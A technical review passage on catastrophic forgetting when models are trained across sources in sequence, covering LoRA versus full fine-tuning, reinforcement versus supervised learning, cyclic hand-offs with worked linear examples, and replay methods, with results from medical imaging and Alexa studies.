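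*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On four sets of questions, the model learned almost exactly the same number of new answers with either method. It lost between 9.3% and 46.5% of its previously correct answers with full fine-tuning, and between 8.4% and 50.4% with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found little difference between the methods. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), full fine-tuning on clinical guidelines lowered a model's scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 to 4.7 points, while LoRA lowered them more and taught the model less. Among adapters, LoRA is still a reasonable choice. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings.

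Part of LoRA's protection against forgetting comes from keeping some layers frozen. In the Korean experiments, Han and colleagues found that a Qwen model's loss on old text rose by only 0.12 nats when they trained it with LoRA and froze the output layer. The loss rose by 2.82 nats when they also trained the output layer at the high learning rate that suits LoRA.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

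In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Researchers call the model's own answers *on-policy* data because they come from its current *policy*, the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. They used a language model with 3 billion weights for mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and another model for a robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare versions that were equally good at the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their ability on unrelated tests, while the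 supervised models lost much of theirs, most steeply in mathematics.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original policy $\pi_0$ and the new policy $\pi$, averaged over questions $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

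The measure is zero if the two policies give every answer $y$ the same probability, and grows as they diverge. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. In a small image network it accounted for 96%, compared with 34–58% for measures of how much the weights had changed.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to one wording of the correct answer, 0.05 to another correct wording, and 0.65 to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning samples the first wording six times as often as the second, so training on only the correct samples moves the model toward probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are always right, this one is nearest to the original model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The distance here is 1.05.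 A supervised data set that always uses the second wording pulls the model toward probabilities of 0 and 1, at a distance of 3.0. The proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the small network.

The researchers also tested the explanation on that network. It had learned to recognise digits and clothes, and then had to learn only whether a digit was even or odd, with any digit of the right kind counting as correct. They used the correct answers closest to the network's existing outputs as labels. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the target mattered more than the algorithm.

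*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for two models, in percentage points. "Loss elsewhere" is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
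|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

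Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is the reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. In their experiments, a model trained with supervised learning also forgot little if it wrote new training answers at the start of every epoch and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Having the original model write the answers once, before training, was not enough. But the KL divergence did not always track forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) raises a similar reservation, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

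A stronger objection is that the tests were too easy. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that some earlier comparisons used tasks released years before the model, which may have been in its pretraining data. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five recent tasks in turn, all combining images and text. With supervised training, its average accuracy was 62.8% when each task was tested right after training on it, and 40.3% when all five were tested at the end. With GRPO, the reinforcement method in the table above, the figures were 59.3% and 48.5%, and with a newer method, GSPO, 70.1% and 55.9%. GRPO lost roughly half as much accuracy as supervised training, but a loss of 11 points is still large.

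Luo and colleagues argue that the KL divergence should be measured on the old tasks, since that is where forgetting happens. Staying close to the old model on the new task protects an old task only if the two tasks are similar. In a hand-off, however, the old tasks' data are held by another source. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a severe case of forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, with all its weights free to change. The model improved on the kind of problem it was trained on, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.458 to 0.222. Runs with LoRA kept their original score, though they differed in other ways too.

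Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, which a hospital's notes or a company's reports do not provide by themselves.

### Safety behaviour

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Like other earlier learning, this behaviour can be weakened by later training, even when the new data are harmless. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured this effect after fine-tuning models on school mathematics problems. Models that had moved further from their starting point in KL divergence had lower safety scores, and larger models lost less. Tests on the new task alone will not reveal such a loss, so someone has to repeat the safety tests after training on the last source.

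## Sending the model round many times in small steps

In a single pass, the model never returns to the first source, so further training there cannot correct the changes to its weights from training on later sources. In a cyclic hand-off, the model returns to each source once per round. How much this helps depends on whether one set of weights can fit all the sources and on how long the model trains at each stop.

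### The two-source example again

When the two sources' inputs lie 45 degrees apart, the weights after one visit to each are (1.5, 0.5), and the model outputs 1.5 at source 1 instead of the correct 1. Training at source 1 again changes only the first weight, moving the weights to (1, 0.5). The output at source 2 is now 0.35 too low, and training there raises both weights by 0.25, to (1.25, 0.75). The error at source 1 is then 0.25, half of what it was after the first round. A third round brings the weights to (1.125, 0.875) and the error to 0.125. The weights approach the true values of (1, 1), although no data moves between the sources.

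At any other angle $\theta$ between the inputs, each hand-off multiplies the distance to the true weights by $\cos\theta$. A full round contains two hand-offs, so the error at source 1 after $n$ rounds is

$$e_n = \sin\theta\cos\theta\,(\cos^2\theta)^{n-1}$$

| Angle between the inputs | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
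| 30° | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.244 | 0.033 | below 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.171 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At both 10 and 80 degrees, the model forgets the same amount in the first round. At 80 degrees one more round repairs nearly all of it, while at 10 degrees most of the error remains after ten rounds. Two nearly aligned sources provide almost the same information about the weights, and little about the direction in which the weights are still wrong. After ten rounds at 10 degrees the weights are about (1.13, 0.26). These weights are tolerable at the two sources, but a third hospital whose patients have the input (0, 1) would get 0.26 instead of 1.

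The most harmful angle therefore shrinks with more rounds, from 45 degrees after one round to 13 degrees after ten and 4 degrees after a hundred. The error at that angle falls from 0.5 to 0.14 to 0.04. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* proves that for two sources the worst-case average squared error after $k$ visits is close to $1/(2e(k-1))$, where $e \approx 2.718$. There is no such guarantee for the distance to the true weights, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the angle is small enough.

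### Many sources and the order of visits

With three or more sources in a fixed cycle, the guarantees are much weaker. For $T$ sources and $k$ visits, *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* proves that the worst-case average squared error is at least $T^2/(24ek)$ and at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ if the model makes more than $T$ rounds. A second upper bound, $T^2(d-r)/(2k)$, is tighter for small models. Here $d$ is the number of weights and $r$ is the largest number of independent inputs at any source. Evron and colleagues list a later upper bound by Kong and colleagues, proportional to $T^3/k$. A round has $T$ visits, so the lower bound after $n$ rounds is about $T/(65n)$. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of sources.

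When each source closely resembles the one before it, a fixed cycle can be slow, just as a single pass can go badly wrong. For example, a model with two weights might visit ten sources with one example each. The lines of weights that fit the sources all cross at the true weights, and each line is turned 18 degrees further than the previous one, so the ten lines cover the half circle evenly. In a fixed cycle, every visit multiplies the distance to the true weights by $\cos 18°$, or about 0.95, so one round of ten visits leaves 37% of the squared distance.

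If a server instead picks the next source at random each time, with all ten equally likely, the squared distance to the true weights halves on average at every visit, because the average of $\cos^2$ over the ten possible angles is exactly one half. After ten visits, 0.1% of it remains on average. A fixed order that went from the first line straight to the one at right angles to it would be faster still, since that step lands on the true weights, but nobody knows the angles in advance. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* reports a similar comparison with 128 single-example sources, where the model also forgot less under the random order than under the fixed cycle. Tsipory and colleagues propose combining a random order with their rule of sending the model wherever it will move the most, which can fail on its own.

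The bounds on expected forgetting for random orders do not grow with the number of sources. The 2022 bound was $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average number of independent inputs per source. It is of little use for a large network, because $d$, the size of the model, may be in the billions. Evron and colleagues removed this dependence by showing that a complete visit to one source is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a slightly altered loss. Their bound for visits drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is $5/(\sqrt[4]{k}-1)$.

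They also proved the first bound for a random order in which the model visits each source only once. Before that, every known guarantee involved repeated visits, either in a fixed cycle or at random, so nobody could tell whether a random order was enough by itself. It is, in a long enough sequence. The expected loss, which in their paper is half the average squared error, is at most the smaller of

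$$\frac{7}{\sqrt[4]{k-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d-\bar r+1}{k-1}$$

for data and true weights of size at most 1. In the two-weight model with one example per source, the second expression is $2/(k-1)$, and 21 sources bring it down to 0.1. For a large network only the first is any help, and it reaches 0.1 at about 24 million sources. No consortium of hospitals is that large, so the theorem does not justify a single pass through ten or even a thousand sources.

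Later work has greatly improved the rates. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) proved a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, with or without repeated visits. A bound proportional to $1/k$ had long been known for the average of all the versions of the model produced during training, but people normally keep the last version. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, proved the $1/k$ rate for the last version when each visit draws a single equation at random. Two AI systems did most of the work. Gemini Deep Think connected the question to a branch of functional analysis, and ChatGPT Pro then found an elementary proof, which the two researchers checked.

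*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* proves the same rate in a different way and applies it to forgetting, with a bound of roughly $10/k$. The bound that Evron and colleagues proved for random visits with repeats guarantees an expected forgetting of 0.1 only after almost seven million visits, while the new bound guarantees it after about a hundred. Levinstein and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to $1/k$ that applies to every method of learning sources in sequence, so there is little room for further improvement. They matched it in 2025 by adding a penalty for moving the weights, and the newer proofs show that plain training in a random order matches it too.

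Fixed cycles are less well understood. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (2026) gives new bounds for when each source has one example and the model visits the sources in a fixed order. It leaves open the cases where sources have many examples and where no weights fit every source.

### Sources that conflict

When no weights fit every source, repetition alone no longer removes the error. Li and Lyu test their theory on, among others, a model with a single weight $x$ and two sources, whose losses are

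$$L_1(x) = \tfrac12 x^2 + x, \qquad L_2(x) = \tfrac12 x^2 - x$$

Source 1's loss is lowest at $x=-1$ and source 2's at $x=1$. Their average is $\tfrac12x^2$, which is lowest at 0, so training on the pooled data would end there.

A gradient step at source 1 multiplies the distance to −1 by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A visit of $K$ local steps multiplies it by $c=(1-\eta)^K$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $c$ is 0.9 for one step and about 0.48 for seven, and it approaches 0 if the model trains to convergence. If the model arrives at source 1 with weight $x$, it leaves with $-1+c(x+1)$. Source 2 does the same around its own optimum, and the full round gives

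$$x_{\text{new}} = c^2x + (1-c)^2$$

The weight stops changing from round to round when $x_{\text{new}}=x$, which happens at

$$x = \frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

From then on the model always leaves source 2 at this value and source 1 at its negative. If each visit trains to convergence, the two values are 1 and −1. Every round then ends at source 2's optimum, where a single pass would have left the model, so more rounds change nothing. At $c=0.5$ the model alternates between 0.33 and −0.33, and at $c=0.9$ between 0.05 and −0.05.

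A random order helps here as well, but only if the visits are short. In a fixed order, source 2 always trains last, so every round ends with a push in the same direction. If the collaboration draws a new order each round, the last push is sometimes toward 1 and sometimes toward −1, and the pushes partly cancel. The root-mean-square distance from 0 at the end of a round is then $(1-c)^2/\sqrt{1-c^4}$.

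| Share of the distance to the local optimum left after a visit ($c$) | Final distance from 0, fixed order | Typical distance from 0, random order | Rounds until 1% of the effect of the starting weight is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained to convergence) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 230 |

Each round shrinks the influence of the starting weight by a factor of $c^2$, so visits that barely move the model need many more rounds, as the last column shows. Longer visits need fewer rounds but limit how good the model can ever become. One way to handle this tradeoff is to start with long visits and shorten them over time. Lowering the learning rate during training has the same effect on $c$.

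Li and Lyu extend this to any number of sources and weights. Let $w$ be the weights at the start of a round with $M$ sources and $K$ local steps at each, and let $w_{m,k}$ be the weights after $k$ steps at the $m$-th source. To a first approximation, the round changes the weights by

$$-\eta MK\,\nabla L(w)\;-\;\eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla^2L_m(w)\,(w_{m,k}-w)$$

The first term is an ordinary gradient step on the joint loss of all the sources. The second is an error that arises because each source computes its gradients at weights that earlier sources have already moved. The matrix $\nabla^2L_m$ holds the second derivatives of the loss at source $m$ and describes how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. If the weights hardly move within a round, the error is small and the round amounts to one step of pooled training. Li and Lyu estimate that when the sources are visited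 in random order, the movement grows with the square root of the number already visited.

For convex losses, differences between sources contribute $18\,\beta\,\eta^2MK^2\zeta^2$ to Li and Lyu's bound on the excess loss. Here $\beta$ is the largest curvature of any source's loss, and $\zeta^2$ is the average squared length of the sources' gradients at the joint optimum. In the one-weight example $\zeta$ is 1. In the linear example it is 0, because the true weights fit both sources perfectly, which is why even complete training at every stop did no lasting harm there. This part of the bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so running more rounds cannot shrink it by itself. Halving the number of local steps cuts it to a quarter. If the collaboration knows in advance that it will run $R$ rounds, it can set the learning rate roughly in proportion to $1/R$, and for sufficiently curved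 losses this part then falls as $1/R^2$. Li and Lyu also construct cases that match their bound when there are many rounds, so a better proof could not remove this part.

Their analysis also covers sources that miss rounds. If only $S$ of the $M$ sources take part in each round, chosen at random, the bound gains a term proportional to

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{R}\cdot\frac{M-S}{S(M-1)}$$

which falls only as $1/R$. With ten hospitals the second fraction is 0.01 if one hospital sits out each round and 0.11 if five do. A hospital that is offline now and then does little damage, but regular absences can come to dominate the error in a long run.

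A collaboration can partly tell from its loss records whether its sources agree or conflict. If they agree, the loss source 1 measures each time the model returns falls steadily toward zero. If they conflict, that loss levels off above the best source 1 could reach alone, and a large difference between the loss when the model leaves and the loss when it returns means the visits are too long.

### Eighty-three real centres

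Souza and colleagues tested repeated short visits under difficult conditions, using brain scans from 83 real centres. They trained a small three-dimensional image network on 1,410 of the scans to tell patients with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, and tested it on the other 407. They measured the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives 50%.

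Six versions of the cyclic hand-off ran for up to 30 rounds each. The model trained for one, two or five epochs per visit, and it followed either the same order in every round or a new random one. The random order did better at all three visit lengths. With one or two epochs per visit, it matched pooled training from about the 24th round onward. With five epochs, the model stayed below pooled training in either order. The best hand-off reached 83%, compared with 80% for the pooled model.

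The three-point lead is weak evidence that the hand-off is better than pooled training. With 187 patients and 220 healthy people in the test set, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about two points. The researchers also used the test scans to choose when to stop training the pooled model and to compare the hand-off models round by round, and six versions with 30 rounds each offer many chances of a high score by luck. It is safer to conclude that the hand-off roughly equals pooled training, which is still striking because at least 50 of the 83 centres had scans from only one group, either all healthy or all with Parkinson's.

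Such short visits work because they make the hand-off resemble ordinary training. Most pooled training uses *random reshuffling*, in which each epoch covers all the examples once in a new random order, with one step per batch. Li and Lyu point out that this is a special case of sequential training, with each example as a source and a single step per visit. Souza's centres came close to this. They used batches of five scans, and according to *HarmonyTM*, which uses the same centres, 21 of the 83 had fewer than five scans to train on, so an epoch at one of those centres was a single step. Visits averaged about four steps, and the new random order in each round served as the shuffling.

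The resemblance is weaker at the larger centres. The largest, UK Biobank, supplied 245 scans, about 200 of them for training, so one epoch takes about 40 steps and five take about 200. Unlike shuffled batches, each batch also contains scans from only one centre. Souza and colleagues compensated by starting with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the pooled model's, because some centres had as few as one scan. The rate also decayed during training.

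As the researchers lengthened the visits, the AUROC varied more from round to round under the random order but less under the fixed one. Souza and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the network memorised the sequence of centres, overfitted to the centres that always came last, and forgot the early ones. The one-weight example shows the same pattern. In a fixed order the model ends every round at the same wrong value, while in a random order it varies around the right one, and varies more as the visits get longer. A smooth curve therefore does not prove that a hand-off has converged to a good model. The researchers did not measure forgetting itself and left a suitable measure to future work.

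Short visits also helped in other medical studies. In Yamada and colleagues' experiments on lesions in head scans, the cyclic hand-off worked best with two epochs per visit for aneurysms and one for brain metastases. Chang and colleagues had already found that shorter visits helped on the retinal images.

Short visits also have practical drawbacks. Twenty-four rounds through 83 centres take about 2,000 transfers, and 82 centres wait while one trains. The traffic is trivial for a small image network, but it would come to about 260 TB for a 130 GB language model. Because the order changes randomly every round, each centre would receive the model directly from about 20 different centres over 24 rounds, unless a server relays the weights. Souza and colleagues simulated the process on one computer, reading one centre's data at a time, so their results do not cover slow networks or centres that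 drop out.

### Sources of unequal size or mixture

When visits are short, a source's influence on the model depends on the number of steps taken there, not on how many patients it has. Suppose source 1 in the one-weight example has three times as many patients as source 2, which moves the pooled optimum from 0 to −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and two steps at each source, the model ends up swinging between −0.10 and 0.10, because both sources have equal influence. With three steps at source 1 and one at source 2, it swings between −0.58 and −0.42, around the pooled optimum.

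Balachandar, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for data variability in multi-institutional distributed deep learning for medical imaging*, tested this adjustment on simulated hospitals with retinal photographs and chest X-rays, training at each hospital for a number of steps in proportion to its data. On the retinal split with the most unequal hospitals, the cyclic hand-off reached 98.6% of the pooled model's accuracy, which would be a loss of about one point if the pooled accuracy were 80%. Training for one epoch per visit with the same batch size everywhere has the same effect, since a hospital with ten times the data then takes ten times the steps. The drawback is that the largest hospital also gets the longest visit, and the error from long visits grows with the square of their length. Splitting that hospital's data into several shorter visits per round would avoid this but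 would require more transfers.

Differences in the mix of diagnoses need a different correction. If 90% of one hospital's patients are healthy and 10% are ill, ordinary training there biases the model towards answering "healthy". The hospital can sample ill patients more often than they occur in its data, or it can give each ill patient a larger weight in the loss. Both methods bring the hospital's own optimum closer to the joint one, so a visit of the same length moves the model less far from the joint optimum. On the retinal split with the most uneven diagnoses, Balachandar and colleagues reached 98.6% of pooled accuracy with weighted sampling and 99.1% with a weighted loss.

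Neither correction works at a hospital that has no patients of one kind. There are no examples to draw more often, and weighting the only class present just makes the steps longer or shorter. At the Parkinson's centres that supplied patients from a single group, only short visits, small steps and a lucky visiting order could protect the model. The weights also don't correct for differences between scanners and populations, which Balachandar and colleagues list among the remaining problems.

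## Replaying earlier data

A centre whose patients all have Parkinson's disease needs a few scans of healthy people from elsewhere. *Replay* provides these scans. Each source stores some of its examples, and later sources mix them into their own training.

### What a stored example does

When a source finishes training, it sets aside a small sample of its examples with their right answers. Researchers call this store the *memory* or the *buffer*. The next source takes part of its training examples from the buffer and the rest from its own data, and lowers the combined loss

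$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{buffer}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old examples count. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses this loss in parallel training, with each participant clustering its data to find representative examples to keep.

The buffer term restores the gradient from the earlier data, which is missing when the model trains only on the new source. The gradient on a random 100 of hospital A's 1,500 patients points the same way on average as the gradient on all of them, with some noise. This estimate gets worse as training continues, because the model sees the same 100 patients repeatedly and begins to fit them better than the other 1,400.

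In the linear example with the inputs 45 degrees apart, source 1 has one example, so a buffer of one holds all its data. Training at source 2 starts from the weights (1, 0). Suppose each step is large enough that training on either example alone would halve its error. Source 1's error is still zero at the first step, so only source 2's example changes the weights, moving them to (1.25, 0.25). The model now outputs 1.25 at source 1 instead of 1. After that, source 1's example pushes the first weight down while source 2's pushes both weights up. After 20 steps the weights are about (1.01, 0.96), and they approach (1, 1), the only weights that fit both examples. Without the stored example, training ended at (1.5, 0.5).

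A few healthy scans would help the Parkinson's centre in the same way, because training on them pushes the "healthy" score back up.

Replay usually mixes old and new examples, but this is not always the best method. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared mixing with training on the new task first and then revisiting each old task's stored examples in turn. In linear models, revisiting did better when the tasks were dissimilar, because mixing dissimilar tasks can produce conflicting gradients. In deep networks, mixing in only the similar old tasks and then revisiting the dissimilar ones worked better than mixing in all of them.

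### Getting examples without the earlier source's data

Replay requires hospital B to have hospital A's patient data, which handing over the model was meant to avoid. For this reason, Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023) left replay out when they tested remedies for forgetting in models passed between hospitals, in *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning*. Any substitute for the original data has drawbacks, but they considered synthetic examples or extracted features promising.

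An early approach was to give every participant the same small data set. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with federated averaging in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs among ten participants so that each held only one class. The averaged model reached 44% accuracy, compared with about 81% when every participant had an even mixture of classes. They then added the same 4,000 photographs, taken from a separate pool and covering all ten classes, to each participant's data, and accuracy rose to 74%. Accuracy was almost as high when each participant received a random half of the shared photographs and started from a model trained on all of them.

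The shared set was small compared with the total, but it held as many photographs as each participant had of its own. A model trained on the shared photographs alone reached about 60%, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on the participants' data. *FedFMC* (2020) raises the more basic objection that such a set has to represent every participant, and that legal, social and technical barriers often prevent anyone from assembling one. The public BraTS scans might be adequate for brain tumours, but a drug company's compounds probably have no public equivalent.

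Public text can sometimes replace a language model's original training data in replay. Marek and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Because the model's original training data are not public, they replayed text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. When they used the ordinary loss, which rewards predicting the next token, the model forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text on top of Verilog. The same text almost eliminated forgetting when they used it only to keep the model's outputs from changing.

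Stand-in text also protects only the abilities it exercises. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that monitors the loss on the replayed text against the original model's loss and replays more when forgetting appears. The method cannot respond to forgetting that leaves this loss unchanged, but it still reduced forgetting substantially with stand-in text.

### Generated examples

A language model can generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on four tasks with three-digit numbers: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. When they mixed these examples into the training data, the model forgot nothing, whereas ordinary training wiped out its accuracy on the earlier tasks. For the Llama model, they supplied only the start-of-text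 marker, and the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial or the start of a Python program. Replaying those passages while holding the outputs steady prevented nearly all the forgetting. Replay also allowed higher learning rates, which shortened training.

In a hand-off, the next company could generate replay samples using only the weights it receives. Marek and colleagues did not test that case, however. Their Llama model generated general text, and text from a predecessor's few private documents would presumably make up a tiny share of what a large model writes unprompted. If the samples did reproduce those documents, the next company would be able to read them.

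An image classifier cannot generate images, so a second network has to be trained to do it. In the methods reviewed in *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Kang, Tu and Lee, 2026), a server often builds this generator by working backwards from the shared classifier, using either a pretrained text model or the averages stored in the classifier's batch normalisation layers. The participants then have to train on the generated images as well as their own. According to *From Selection to Scheduling* (2026), many researchers prefer to store real examples because of the computation that generation requires and the poor quality of the samples.

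Kang and colleagues *condense* data instead. Each participant adjusts a few synthetic images per class until their average representation and output scores match those of the participant's real images, then uploads them. A server then trains the model on all participants' synthetic images, old and new. On three photograph collections, the method beat eight others in all nine settings, by up to 31.1 percentage points. But the synthetic images start out as copies of real ones, and by default there is no guarantee that they reveal little about the originals. For that, a participant has to start from random noise and train with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can affect the result and adds noise to hide the remaining effect.

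### Stored features

A source can also store what the network computes from an example instead of the example itself. Eslaminia, Nahrstedt and Shao (2026), in *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline*, studied a factory that joins after three others have trained a model to recognise the condition of ultrasonic welding equipment and then disconnected. The new factory's records are unlabelled and include three damaged-tool conditions that the model was not trained on.

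Each of the first three factories leaves behind one *prototype* for each of the six old conditions, 18 in all. A prototype is a list of 150 numbers, the average activation of an early layer over that factory's records of that condition. The new factory feeds the prototypes into the rest of the network while it trains on its own records. The researchers also tried an alternative in which the new factory keeps three of its own records for each old condition and replays those instead.

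Both methods kept accuracy on the old conditions at 0.868 or higher, and the difference between them was smaller than the effect of a single test record. With only 54 test records, the experiment cannot rank them. Eslaminia and colleagues would choose by what each method discloses, since sharing prototypes reveals averages from the earlier factories and using a factory's own records reveals nothing. The second method requires the new factory to have seen the old conditions, so a factory with only damaged tools would have no such records to keep.

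Prototypes describe old data in terms of one layer's outputs, so they become obsolete if that layer changes. Eslaminia and colleagues therefore froze the layer, which prevents it from adapting to a new scanner. Averages also hide individual patients poorly when they cover few of them. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare condition, the average for that condition is that patient's activation.

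Prototypes can also supplement other methods of reducing forgetting. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), four sites trained a model on a sequence of chest X-ray tasks, and by the third task its AUROC on the first had dropped by nearly 10 points. Protecting important weights reduced the drop to about 4 points, and adding prototypes to a version of that method reduced it to about 2.

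### The Amazon study

A source may freely replay its own past data, and this helps when its data change over time. In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues tested this on transcripts of requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They removed information linking the requests to users, chose 10,000 devices at random, and divided 50 weeks of requests into ten windows. They trained BERT by federated averaging on the first four weeks of each window, with 800 devices in each round, and tested it on the fifth. Each window's model started from the previous one.

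The researchers derived replay from a definition of forgetting. For an earlier window, they defined it as the current model's loss minus the lowest loss that any previous model had achieved there. They then looked for weights that minimise the current window's loss plus $\lambda$ times the forgetting on all earlier windows. The lowest previous losses are fixed numbers, so they do not affect which weights are best. What remains is

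$$L(X_t, w) + \lambda \sum_{t'<t} L(X_{t'}, w)$$

where $X_t$ is the data from window $t$. This is training on the new data and all the old data together. A device cannot keep all the old data, so a random sample drawn evenly from the past is the natural replacement.

Devices kept up to 10, 100 or 1,000 past requests. Keeping 10 helped considerably, and keeping 100 worked best for most ways of choosing which requests to keep. Results got worse with 1,000 because old requests far outnumbered new ones on most devices, and the model overfitted to the old requests.

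The rule for choosing which requests to store also mattered. The simplest rule drew at random from everything on the device at the end of a window, so on active devices the oldest requests soon disappeared. Keeping each window's share roughly equal did best. A rule that always filled 80% of the store from the latest window did almost as well, though a full store of 100 then holds about 80 requests from the latest window, 16 from the one before and 4 from all earlier ones. The success of such an uneven store suggests that Alexa requests change slowly, so this is probably a milder test than a change of hospital.

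With 100 stored requests, these two rules slightly outperformed a model trained on all ten windows in parallel and showed almost no forgetting on the combined test data. Penalising changes to the weights did worse and would have required each device to store about 100 million numbers.

The result does not apply to a hospital whose data stay the same, because replaying its past data adds nothing to its current data. Chiou, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Class and Domain Information to Address Domain Shift in Federated Learning* that if participants cannot share their stored data, the data help only when those participants meet new tasks. Kang and colleagues add that a participant which replays only its own examples keeps any imbalance in its data.

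### How much memory is enough

Results on memory size differ partly because researchers measure different things. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the buffer from empty to all of the old data and measured the accuracy of both the network and a linear probe on its hidden layers. A small buffer kept the old classes separable in the hidden layers, but the output layer needed a far larger one to classify them accurately. The network matched the probe only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

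The output layer can overfit a small replay buffer. Suppose the buffer holds five images of a class, and the last hidden layer has 512 dimensions. Five points vary around their average in at most four directions, so the buffer gives no information about how the class spreads out in the other 508. Many different output layers classify the five images perfectly, but most of them do poorly on the class as a whole. Long training makes this worse by squeezing each class's stored examples almost into a single point. It also pushes that point farther out than the class's true average.

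A few hundred stored examples are often enough for small problems when the measure is overall forgetting. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports 20 changes of task, each tested with buffers of 0 to 1,000 examples. Reducing forgetting to the 10% target took a median of 100 examples and never more than 325. The first 25 examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst. But a buffer needs examples from every class. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) found 50 images far too few for a problem with 100 classes, since at least half the classes have none.

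The balance of classes in the replayed data can matter more than the number of examples. *Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which examples to keep, using ten participants with uneven data. In Re-Fed, each participant keeps the examples that a local model rates as most informative. In FedCBDR, a server uses disguised features to choose examples so that the participants' buffers together hold similar numbers of each class. The examples stay with the participants. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

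| Images stored per task | Re-Fed | FedCBDR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 150 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 42.9 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 450 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 | 36.4 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,500 | 41.8 | 51.1 |

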